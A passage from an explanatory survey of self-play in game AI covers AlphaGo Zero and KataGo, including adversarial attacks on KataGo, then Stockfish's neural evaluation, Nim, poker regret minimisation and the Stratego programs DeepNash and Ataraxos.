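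*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) explains mathematically why this works. The visit counts approximately solve the standard optimisation problem of raising the expected value while staying close to the network's own probabilities. The network therefore gets a better training target at every move. In *Eric Jang*, an interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, Dwarkesh Patel contrasts this with basic reinforcement learning for language models, which has to work out which of 100,000 or more tokens (pieces of text) led to a right answer.

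However, *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that search produces a better policy only as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. If C were a losing move but the network wrongly valued it at 0.6, the same twenty simulations would train the network to play it.

### Results and cost

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, using four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) against the older program's 48. After 40 days, it won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a 2017 version that had won all 60 of its games against professionals. Master also ran on four TPUs, so this is the fairer comparison. DeepMind found that training on human games gave faster progress at first but a weaker player in the end.

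Replications soon followed. Volunteers donated GPU time to Leela Zero, an open-source program, and Facebook built ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Both programs needed a great deal of computing. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presented KataGo, which needed much less, and compared the programs' computing requirements.

| Program | Hardware for self-play | Time | Total |
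|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, playing Go | 5,000 TPUs | several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | up to 28 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

KataGo played 4.2 million games in that run and then beat ELF OpenGo in 60% to 64% of games, depending on the match settings. TPU-years and GPU-years aren't directly comparable, but ELF used the same type of GPU as KataGo, and Wu estimates that KataGo used about one-fiftieth of ELF's computation.

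KataGo shortened training partly by varying the size of its searches. Each search gives a policy target for one position, but a whole game gives only one result for the value forecast to learn from. Smaller searches produce more games in the same time but worse policy targets. KataGo therefore ran a full search on a quarter of its turns and a quick one on the rest, and it learned moves only from the full searches. Without this method, training took 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength.

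Other gains came from techniques specific to Go. Wu also trained the network to forecast the final score and which player would own each point of the board. When the network loses because it misjudged one corner, the error in its ownership forecast shows where the mistake was, which the game's result alone does not. Training took 1.65 times as long without these forecasts, and 1.55 times as long without the hand-made Go inputs and two small rules about passing.

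These figures come from two-day training runs, so they are approximate, but they suggest that hand-written knowledge in Go now saves computing time more than it adds strength. Jang estimates that building a strong Go program today, with AI tools writing the code, costs a few thousand dollars in rented computing.

### What people still supplied

As with AlphaZero, people gave AlphaGo Zero the rules and the random noise that made it explore. They also chose a convolutional network, used Go's symmetry to turn every training position into eight rotated and reflected copies, and tuned the search settings automatically for Go.

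Some of this was unnecessary. AlphaZero dropped the symmetry copies, the 55% test and the tuning for each game, and still won by 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. However, it trained on far more hardware than most groups could afford.

KataGo has more human-written input features, which mark how many empty points remain next to a group, which areas are safe however the opponent plays, and which stones a ladder (a long forced chase) can capture. Because of these features, KataGo does not count as a complete shift to self-play by the standard applied to Stockfish, although its evaluation weights and all its training data come from self-play.

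People also had to supply a verifier. Human players end a game by agreeing which stones are dead, and they play on if they disagree. Jang explains that a computer needs an unambiguous rule, so Go programs train with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which counts every stone left on the board as alive.

### Trained adversaries

A program that trains by self-play meets only opponents that play as it does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. By then KataGo had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as many as in Wu's original run.

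Wang and colleagues trained their adversary much as AlphaGo Zero was trained, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. Because the adversary started from random play, they matched it first with early versions of KataGo, then with later ones, and finally with versions that searched more.

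One adversary exploited the scoring rule by leaving a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory. KataGo treated the stones as dead and passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and under Tromp-Taylor scoring KataGo lost the territory because the stones were still on the board. The adversary trained with 0.13% of the compute used for KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A hand-written rule that kept KataGo from passing too early stopped the attack completely.

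With that loophole closed, Wang and colleagues trained another adversary, which found a more serious flaw. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and this confidence often drops only one move before the capture. Training the adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at that setting.

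More search helped only a little. At ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. This is probably because the search relies on the network's value estimates, so it will keep treating a doomed ring of stones as safe for as long as the network rates it safe.

The ring adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human professionals, but the adversary plays bad Go and loses even to amateurs. The results form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. In theory, idealised self-play converges to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training did not come close to one.

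People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

### How far defences helped

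From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions that people had set up. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. New adversaries overcame all three defences.

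| Defended program | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
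| Vision transformer | adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack is the only one of these that doesn't use a ring. It tricks KataGo into giving away two stones where the rule against repeating a position stops it from recapturing.

The defences did make attacks harder. The new adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won only 4% when that program ran 4,096 simulations per move. Defending against a known attack also takes little compute. But each defence worked mainly against the ring attacks in its training, and new variants still succeeded, though a human would find them no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, since a learner whose only opponent is a copy of itself may never explore the positions that expose a shared mistake. Their transformer result rules out the convolutional design as the cause, but the cause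 could still be a weakness of deep learning in general.

People still contribute to Go programs after the shift to self-play. KataGo learned to handle ring positions only after people found them and added them to its training. This is not a reason to return to hand-written programs, which strong players could beat even when giving them far larger handicaps.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

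Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in an exhibition match in Seoul that marked ten years since AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. Shin received a two-stone handicap, which Korea JoongAng Daily values at roughly 18 points. KataGo won the first game on July 17. Shin won the second by 4.5 points after 290 moves and the third, on July 21, by 11.5 points after 221 moves.

Shin doesn't seem to have relied on a blind spot like the ring. In the second game, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, he followed a standard corner sequence of more than 50 moves without error, which settled a quarter of the board early. His 102nd move cut a large white group in two, and the fight that followed secured his lead. The Korea Times reports that the handicap gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the final game, and that the estimate never fell below 95%.

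The match provides little evidence about play without a handicap, and three games are a small sample even for judging the handicap. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 22% of the time. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Still, some analysts had thought a human might need six. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, credited ten years of training with Go programs and thought even three stones would have been difficult without it.

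Shin also remarked that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. Self-play may be part of the reason. Such risks can pay off when a human opponent makes a mistake, but they rarely work against an equally strong copy of itself, so KataGo would have had little chance to learn to take them.

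## Chess engines after AlphaZero, 2017–2026

Chess and shogi were a harder test for self-play than Go because their hand-written programs had already beaten human champions. AlphaZero defeated the leading program in each game, but self-taught engines did not take over chess. Stockfish, the chess program AlphaZero had beaten, replaced its hand-written evaluation with a neural network over the next six years but kept its hand-written search. Its developers still rank it first in 2026.

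### AlphaZero's two matches with Stockfish

AlphaZero used AlphaGo Zero's training loop with few changes. DeepMind used the same training method for every game but trained a separate network for each one, and Plaat notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

AlphaZero trained for nine hours on chess and twelve on shogi. In test games at one second per move, it overtook Stockfish after four hours and Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, after less than two. These times are short only because 5,000 TPUs generated games in parallel. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip.

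Silver and colleagues then played 100 games against each program. AlphaZero beat Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws, and beat Stockfish without losing a game. Chess players and programmers soon objected to the conditions. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, collected reactions from eight grandmasters and from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Romstad had four complaints:

- Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into deciding when to think longer, which is useless at a fixed minute per move.
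- The version of Stockfish was a year old.
- It ran with more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested.
- Its hash table, the memory where it stores positions it has already searched, was far too small for that many threads.

Under more normal conditions, he expected many more draws.

DeepMind played a longer match in early 2018 and reported it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018). *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) gives some of the settings.

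| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57% |
| Implied Elo gap | 100 | 52 |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84% of games. The Elo gap fell by about half, but AlphaZero still won clearly. It also beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a version with a strong opening book (a stored list of good first moves). Stockfish won more games with the book, but some of AlphaZero's losses came from randomness that DeepMind had added to its opening moves to avoid repeated games. AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. According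 to Pete, Stockfish came out ahead only when it had thirty times as much time as AlphaZero.

The second match did not settle the objection about hardware. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had exaggerated in complaining that AlphaZero ran on a Google supercomputer and Stockfish on something like his laptop, since AlphaZero needed the 5,000 chips only for training and played on one machine with four TPUs. But in the second match, both programs had 44 ordinary cores, and AlphaZero also had four TPUs, which Stockfish can't use. There is no obvious way to give two such different programs equal hardware. The matches do show that a self-taught evaluation, with chips suited to running it, could make up for searching a thousand times fewer positions, 60,000 per second against Stockfish's 60 million.

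### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero. Romstad thought hobbyists could build such a program only by pooling many volunteers' computers, and the open-source project Leela Chess Zero did so. Leela learns from self-play with tree search, as AlphaZero did. Its later networks are larger, with 30 blocks of layers compared with AlphaZero's 20.

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) compared AlphaZero and Leela on a position for which AlphaZero's assessments are public. After examining more than four million positions, AlphaZero gave White a 73.5% chance of winning and Leela gave 73.1%. The paper also reports that Leela matched AlphaZero's result against Stockfish 8 on comparable hardware. On popular rating lists in August 2021, however, Leela had 3336 points, Stockfish 8 had 3375 and Stockfish 14 had 3555. Leela probably rated lower because the lists ran it on weaker hardware.

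### A network fast enough for alpha-beta search

Before 2018, chess programs that combined a neural network with alpha-beta search couldn't compete with programs that used faster, hand-written evaluations. Silver and colleagues suggested that, besides speed, the large errors a network sometimes makes were an obstacle. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so these errors tend to cancel, while minimax can carry the largest error back to the current position. If these errors were the decisive obstacle, a chess program would need a search other than minimax to benefit from a neural network.

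In 2018, Yu Nasu introduced the efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE) for shogi programs that used alpha-beta search. The Chessprogramming Wiki credits Hisayori Noda, known as Nodchip, with bringing it to Stockfish in 2019.

NNUE saves time because a chess move changes very little of the board. In a simplified version, each input is 1 if a particular piece stands on a particular square, and 0 otherwise. The first layer of the network keeps a list of running totals,

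**h** = **b** + the sum of **w**ᵢ over every input i that is 1

where **b** is a fixed starting list and **w**ᵢ is the list of weights for input i. When a piece moves, one input turns off and another turns on, so the program needs only

**h**′ = **h** − **w**(old square) + **w**(new square)

In a made-up example, a layer has three totals, currently (1.6, 0.7, −0.2). A knight on g1 contributes (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), and a knight on f3 would contribute (0.5, 0.1, 0.3). When the knight moves from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the g1 values and adds the f3 values, which gives (1.9, 0.9, −0.3). With 32 pieces on the board, this takes one subtraction and one addition instead of 32 additions. A capture takes one more subtraction. In Stockfish, the inputs also depend on the king's position, so a king move requires more recalculation. The later layers run in full every time, but they are small.

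According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, NNUE roughly halved Stockfish's search speed. With ideal alpha-beta pruning, halving the speed reduces search depth by about 0.4 half-moves, while running a thousand times slower would reduce it by almost four. Stockfish prunes more than this, so it probably lost more depth, but a small network still had far less lost depth to make up for than one like AlphaZero's would have had.

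The network more than made up for the loss. Stockfish gained 93 Elo in one test and 89 Elo in a 40,000-game test with twice the thinking time and eight threads. Large errors in the network therefore did not ruin alpha-beta search, at least for a network trained on scores from a search. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival engine Komodo, had predicted in 2018 that the strongest engine would probably combine neural networks with alpha-beta search.

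### How Stockfish dropped its hand-written evaluation

Stockfish's developers added the NNUE network on August 6, 2020. A code change from the same day, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, initially limited the network to positions with fairly equal material. The faster hand-written evaluation handled the rest, where one side was usually winning and precise evaluation mattered less. According to the wiki article *Stockfish NNUE*, this hybrid ran up to 10% faster and gained about 20 Elo.

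Stockfish 12, the first release with the network on by default, came out on September 2, 2020. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers puts it about 130 Elo points above Stockfish 11.

Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written evaluation in version 16.1, released in February 2024, according to their release notes (*Stockfish 16.1*, 2024), although the Chessprogramming wiki dates the removal to Stockfish 16, from June 2023. Version 16.1 also added a second, smaller network for positions that are easy to decide, which was much the same job the hand-written evaluation had done in the hybrid. Version 19 dropped the small network too, because it had performed poorly in some positions.

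### Learning from Leela's games

The search scores used to train the first Stockfish networks presumably came from the hand-written evaluation, at least initially, so human judgement shaped much of how the networks evaluated positions.

Stockfish 14, released in July 2021, was trained on billions of positions shared by the Leela team. For version 19, the Stockfish project reports using hundreds of billions of training positions and rescoring all of them with a strong Leela network. Leela learned to evaluate positions from the results of its own games, and Stockfish learns to reproduce those evaluations with a network small enough for a very fast search. Stockfish's evaluation therefore depends on Leela's self-play.

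| Version | Evaluation | Source of training scores | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 11 and earlier | hand-written | none | hand-written rules |
| Stockfish 12 (2020) | network for balanced positions, hand-written for the rest | Stockfish's own search | hand-written rules |
| Stockfish 14 (2021) | network, with the hand-written evaluation still available | includes Leela's data | hand-written rules |
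| Stockfish 16.1 (2024) | two networks | includes Leela's data | hand-written rules |
| Stockfish 19 (2026) | one network | a Leela network | hand-written rules |

Stockfish's developers have also gone back to designing some inputs by hand. Version 18 added inputs for threats between pieces, and version 19 removed the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Threats and pawn structure were terms in the old hand-written evaluation, but training now determines how much they count. Like KataGo's hand-made inputs, these leave the shift away from human engineering incomplete even within the evaluation.

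### The search that people still write

Besides the lines that alpha-beta search can safely skip, Stockfish skips many others that probably don't matter. Silver and colleagues describe several of the rules for this:

- Null-move pruning imagines that the player to move passes. If the position is still so good that the opponent would have avoided it, the program stops searching there.
- Futility pruning skips moves when even the largest likely improvement in the score would not be enough to change the choice.
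- Late move reductions sort the moves by how promising they look and search the later ones less deeply.

Pruning rules rely on human knowledge of chess. Null-move pruning, for example, assumes that having the move is an advantage. This is nearly always true, but it fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse. Programmers therefore add simple checks for positions where zugzwang is likely.

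Speed matters in chess because a single exact sequence can decide a game. Zhou and Riis give a position from a game between Stockfish 12 and Leela in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela's network gave the winning rook move a probability of 16.5% but ranked another rook move higher, at 35.9%. Leela hadn't found the mate after examining over a million positions, whereas a conventional alpha-beta search would typically find it almost at once. On the most powerful hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second.

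Fast programs also take little computing time to test. Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers, plays each proposed version of Stockfish against the current one. In the 60,000-game test of NNUE, each side had ten seconds for the whole game plus a tenth of a second per move, and the result was accurate to about 2 Elo points. Getting within 1 point would take roughly 260,000 games. Developers can therefore tell whether a plausible pruning rule gains or loses a few points before deciding whether to keep it.

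Stockfish's development resembles Pollack and Blair's hill-climbing for backgammon, except that people write the challengers. Although its search rules have held up over an enormous number of games between its own versions, people devised those rules.

### Engine standings in 2026

Stockfish 19 is the latest major release of Stockfish, which its developers say consistently takes first place in engine championships. In their tests, version 18 gained up to 46 Elo over version 17, and version 19 gained up to 44 more. Version 19 won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost, where a pair is two games from the same opening with the colours swapped. These gains are measured against earlier versions, so they don't show how far Stockfish is ahead of other engines.

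Leela is Stockfish's best-documented rival. When Stockfish 16 came out in 2023, Stockfish had just won the final of the 24th season of the Top Chess Engine Championship, and Leela had been the challenger in most of the recent finals. But the two are hard to treat as competing methods, because Stockfish learned its evaluation from Leela.

### Nim, where self-play fails

Nim seems better suited to self-play than chess. Players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The rules are exact, games take very little compute to simulate, and the winner is always clear at the end. Mathematicians have known how to play Nim perfectly since 1901.

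The winning method depends on parity, which means whether a number is odd or even. Take heaps of 3, 4 and 5 counters, and write each heap as a sum of fours, twos and ones:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The player to move can win if any column has an odd number of 1s. Here the twos column is odd, and the only winning move of the twelve legal ones is to take two counters from the heap of 3. This leaves 1, 4 and 5, and every column is even. The opponent's next move must change exactly one heap, so it makes at least one column odd. The first player can always make all the columns even again. Suppose the opponent takes three counters from the heap of 5, leaving 1, 4 and 2. The first player takes one from the heap of 4, leaving 1, 3 and 2, which makes every column even. The columns are also even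 when no counters are left, so the player who keeps making them even takes the last counter.

Because the winner in Nim depends on parity, seeing only some of the heaps doesn't help a player judge who is winning. Suppose two heaps of up to 7 counters are visible and a third is hidden, equally likely to hold any number from 0 to 7. Whatever the visible heaps contain, exactly one of the eight possibilities is lost for the player to move. In chess, a player who can see most of the board can usually make a decent guess. Nim also has no equivalent of backgammon's "blots are bad", a simple rule that a network can learn first and improve on later.

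Zhou and Riis built an AlphaZero-style program and trained it on Nim boards with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. It learned to win on very small boards but got much worse as they added heaps. It could handle fewer than ten heaps, when they would have expected 50 or more. On larger boards, the policy network chose moves and the value network predicted the winner no better than random guessing. Adjusting the training settings hardly helped.

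A system may succeed on small boards without learning the rule. Five heaps of this kind allow only 3,840 positions, few enough to memorise, while ten heaps allow about 3.7 billion. Search also helps on small boards because it can reach the end of the game.

Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", a program that can win from the normal starting position, from an "expert", one that finds the best move in any position. In a game of Nim that starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1, a champion only has to memorise the right first move, because each turn after that removes one heap. An expert must be able to judge any position in the same game, so it has to work out whether the number of single counters left is odd or even. The Go program KataGo is also a champion but not an expert, because it beats professionals but misjudges ring-shaped groups.

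The same weakness appears in chess on a smaller scale. Zhou and Riis tested Leela on a pawn endgame that works like a Nim position with heaps of 3 and 2, where each move removes one or two counters. Leela's policy network assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. Its value network evaluated the winning move correctly, and the search corrected the mistake after examining three positions. On a large Nim board, the search can't rely on the value network or a nearby end of the game to correct such mistakes.

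Zhou and Riis attribute the difficulty more to the networks than to self-play. Researchers have built networks with fixed weights that compute parity perfectly, so the difficulty lies in learning it from examples. In earlier work, Zhou and Riis found that a modest share of wrong answers in the training data reduced a network to guessing on moderately long inputs. Self-play produces many wrong answers at the start, because a player who moves at random often loses from a winning position. The value network then learns nothing useful, so the search finds no better moves for training the policy network, and the next round of games is no better than the last.

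A few lines of hand-written code can play Nim perfectly with any number of heaps. To replace hand-written knowledge, self-play therefore needs more than exact rules, a reliable verifier and practice games that take little compute. The learner's early games, which are mostly bad, must also contain a pattern that its network can learn.

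## Games with hidden information, 2007–2026

Poker players can't see each other's cards, and Stratego players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces, whereas chess, Go and backgammon players can see the whole position. Self-play can still work in games with hidden information, but AlphaZero's training loop can't be used on them unchanged. Poker programs based on self-play beat leading professionals in 2017. Programs didn't reach that level in Stratego until 2025, and none has yet mastered the whole of bridge.

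### Why bluffing defeats simple self-play

In a small betting game, Anna and Ben each put one chip in the pot. Anna gets an ace or a queen with equal probability, Ben always has a king, and the higher card wins. Anna can check, which ends the betting, or bet one more chip. If she bets, Ben either folds or calls by adding one chip. Anna should always bet with an ace, but it is less obvious how often she should bluff with a queen.

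If Anna never bluffs, Ben should fold whenever she bets. But if he always folds, she should bluff with every queen. Then Ben should always call, which makes bluffing a mistake, and the cycle repeats. Naive self-play can cycle through these strategies endlessly, as it can in rock-paper-scissors, and some opponent can exploit whichever one it stops on.

In equilibrium, both players mix their actions. Ben risks one chip to win three when he calls, so if Anna bluffs with a fraction b of her queens, he does equally well by calling or folding when 3b = 1, or b = 1/3. Anna's bluff wins two chips if Ben folds and loses one if he calls, so if he calls a fraction c of the time, she breaks even by bluffing when 2(1 − c) = c, or c = 2/3.

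Hidden information also makes positions harder to evaluate. If Anna bluffs with a third of her queens, calling is worth the same to Ben as folding, but if she bluffs with all of them, calling is worth a chip more than folding, even though Ben sees the same king and the same bet. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that the value of a decision depends on how the players acted earlier and on how they would have acted with other cards or pieces. A network that scores only what is visible on the board, as AlphaZero's does, does not account for this.

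### Regret matching

The regret for a move is how much more it would have earned than what the player actually did. Regret matching, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, adds up these regrets over all rounds and plays each move in proportion to its total, counting negative totals as zero:

p(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(b), 0)

Suppose two copies of a learner play rock-paper-scissors, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and both start with rock. They always play the same mix of moves, so each expects to score 0. The regret for a move is then its expected score against that mix.

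| Round | Mix played (rock, paper, scissors) | Regrets from this round | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 1 | −2, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0, ½, ½ | 0, −½, ½ | −2, ½, 1½ |

In round 5, both play paper a quarter of the time and scissors three quarters. The mix they play keeps cycling, but its average over all rounds approaches the equilibrium of equal thirds. After four rounds the average is 25% rock, 62.5% paper and 12.5% scissors, and an opponent who always played scissors would win 0.375 points per game against it. After T rounds, no opponent can win more than √(2/T) points per game against the average, a limit of 0.014 after 10,000 rounds.

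### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Poker needs a separate set of regrets for every situation a player can tell apart by their own cards, the public cards and the betting so far. In 2007, Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which updates all of them by

R(I, a) ← R(I, a) + Σ q(h) · [u(h, a) − u(h)]

Here I is the situation, and the sum runs over every hidden state h that fits it, such as each hand the opponent might hold. u(h, a) is the expected payoff of action a, and u(h) is the expected payoff of the player's current mix of actions. q(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent would bring about h. The term "counterfactual" is used because q(h) leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had set out to reach that situation.

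Suppose Ben always folds and Anna bluffs with half her queens. The probability that she has an ace and bets is ½, and the probability that she has a queen and bets is ¼. Ben's regret for not calling rises by ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 3 = 0.25, so he starts to call.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that keeping regret low in each situation keeps it low in the whole game. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies therefore approach an equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) is self-play in the strict sense, although it stores what it learns in a table rather than a neural network.

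### Poker, from grouped hands to learned evaluation

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, shares five public ones and bets in four rounds. There are 1,326 possible private hands, but even the two-player limit version, with fixed bet sizes, has about 3 × 10^14 decision points, far too many for the tables that programs used in 2007. Programmers therefore grouped similar hands and solved the resulting smaller game. A program might treat a king-high flush and a queen-high flush as the same hand, and would then misplay situations where the difference mattered. People designed the early groupings, and later programs computed theirs with clustering algorithms.

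The table compares four poker programs that followed. Margins are in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin.

| Program | Game | Opponents | Margin per hand | Computing for the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus (2015) | two-player limit | none | loses at most about 1 | 900 core-years |
| DeepStack (2016 match) | two-player no-limit | 33 professionals, 44,852 hands | +492 | 175 core-years and half a GPU-year |
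| Libratus (2017) | two-player no-limit | four specialists, 120,000 hands | +147 | about 1,700 core-years |
| Pluribus (2019) | six-player no-limit | five professionals at a time, 10,000 hands | +48 | 1.4 core-years |

Cepheus, from the University of Alberta, dropped the lossy groupings and ran a faster form of CFR on the full limit game until even a perfect opponent could win almost nothing from it. This is a stronger result than winning a match against people, because it covers every possible opponent.

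In no-limit hold'em, players choose how much to bet, which raises the number of decision points above 10^160. DeepStack, from Alberta and two Prague universities, solved a small part of the game at each decision. Where its look-ahead stopped, a neural network estimated the value of every hand from the pot, the public cards and the probability of each hand for both players. Including those probabilities avoids the problem with Ben's king. The network learned from about 11 million random situations that CFR had already solved, much as Stockfish's first networks learned from search scores.

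Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, solved a simplified version of the game by self-play, worked out later betting rounds in more detail during play, and overnight added replies to bet sizes its opponents had used. It did not use a neural network. Its results are better evidence of performance against strong humans than DeepStack's, because all four of its opponents specialised in the two-player game, while only 11 of DeepStack's 33 opponents finished the 3,000 hands they were asked to play.

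Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, used similar methods with a search that needed much less computation, and training it would have cost less than $150 in rented computing. Its margin is less certain, with a standard error of 25. With six players, CFR no longer guarantees an equilibrium, and even an equilibrium strategy would not guarantee against losing, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength comes from the match.

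Poker therefore shifted to self-play without needing a learned evaluation function. ReBeL, a 2020 Facebook program, later trained a network like DeepStack's through self-play and search, which brought poker closer to AlphaZero's method. All these programs still relied on the small number of possible private hands a player can hold.

### Stratego and DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their own side of a 10×10 board. Moving a piece onto an enemy piece starts a battle, which reveals both pieces and removes the weaker one, or both if they are equal. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag. Each player's six bombs can't move but destroy almost anything that attacks them, and the low-ranked spy can remove the top-ranked marshal if it attacks first.

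A Stratego player can arrange the 40 pieces in 40! / (8! · 6! · 5! · 4!³ · 3! · 2!) ways, or about 1.4 × 10^33. A network like DeepStack's would need a separate value for each arrangement, compared with 1,326 for the possible two-card hands in Texas hold'em. Stratego games can also last more than a thousand moves. Hand-written programs had barely reached amateur level.

DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) learned Stratego by self-play without search. Google DeepMind (2022) considered Monte Carlo tree search unworkable for a game this large. DeepNash instead used Regularised Nash Dynamics, which Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes as a repeated cycle of three steps. The first step changes the payoffs to penalise a player for moving away from a reference policy. In the second, self-play converges on a stable point instead of circling, because of that penalty.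 In the third, the stable point becomes the new reference policy. In theory, the stable points approach an equilibrium of the original game, where a player's worst possible average result is 50%.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on Gravon, an online games site, and ranked third there. Sokota and colleagues argue that this result overstates its strength. By then most strong players had left Gravon, whose final 2022 ranking listed only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, but their objections are specific. Given these objections and DeepNash's third-place ranking, it is fair to call its play expert level.

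### How Ataraxos learned

Sokota and colleagues presented Ataraxos in a preprint in November 2025 and in *Nature* on October 1, 2026. Its setup network arranges the 40 pieces one square at a time, and its move network gives a probability to each legal move. Both networks started without human games and trained together, so the setup network learned which arrangements won with the move network's current style of play.

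Unlike AlphaZero, Ataraxos did not use search to choose its training moves. Sokota and colleagues tried doing so, but it produced games too slowly to be worthwhile. They also trained the move network on at most a quarter of the moves, keeping only those that turned out much better or worse than the network predicted. This filter, which they took from self-play research on driving, made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and the final player stronger.

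The most important change was to reduce the size of the updates as the policy improved. For each move, training reduces

−min(r·δ, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·δ) + 0.1·KL(π, π_old) + α·KL(π, ρ)

δ measures how much better the move did than expected, and r is its new probability divided by its old one. The first term raises the probability of good moves, but clipping removes the incentive to change a probability by more than 20% in one round. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the second term keeps the new policy π near the previous one. The third pulls it towards ρ, a policy that picks a piece at random and then moves it at random.

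This pull towards random play stops the copies from circling, as Anna and Ben did, but it also prevents the policy from playing very well, so it has to fade. Its strength in training round t, α, is 0.05 / t^0.3, which falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 over roughly 42,000 rounds. The learning rate also falls, by a factor of 20, because the circling could start again if the pull faded while the updates stayed large. Sokota and colleagues found that fading the pull too fast brought quick early gains but left the policy predictable, often easy to exploit and unable to learn much more. Ataraxos kept the same reference policy throughout and gradually weakened the pull towards it, whereas DeepNash repeatedly replaced its reference policy.

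### Guessing the hidden pieces

For a match, Ataraxos adds a third network, the belief network, which estimates the opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far. It learned from the finished policy's own games, where the pieces' true identities were known. The network produces complete layouts piece by piece, so its guesses are consistent with one another.

The search before each move works as follows.

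1. The belief network samples about 1,000 / m layouts, where m is the number of legal moves. With 50 legal moves, it samples 20.
2. The program tries every legal move in every sampled layout and lets the move network play both sides, up to a total of 40 moves.
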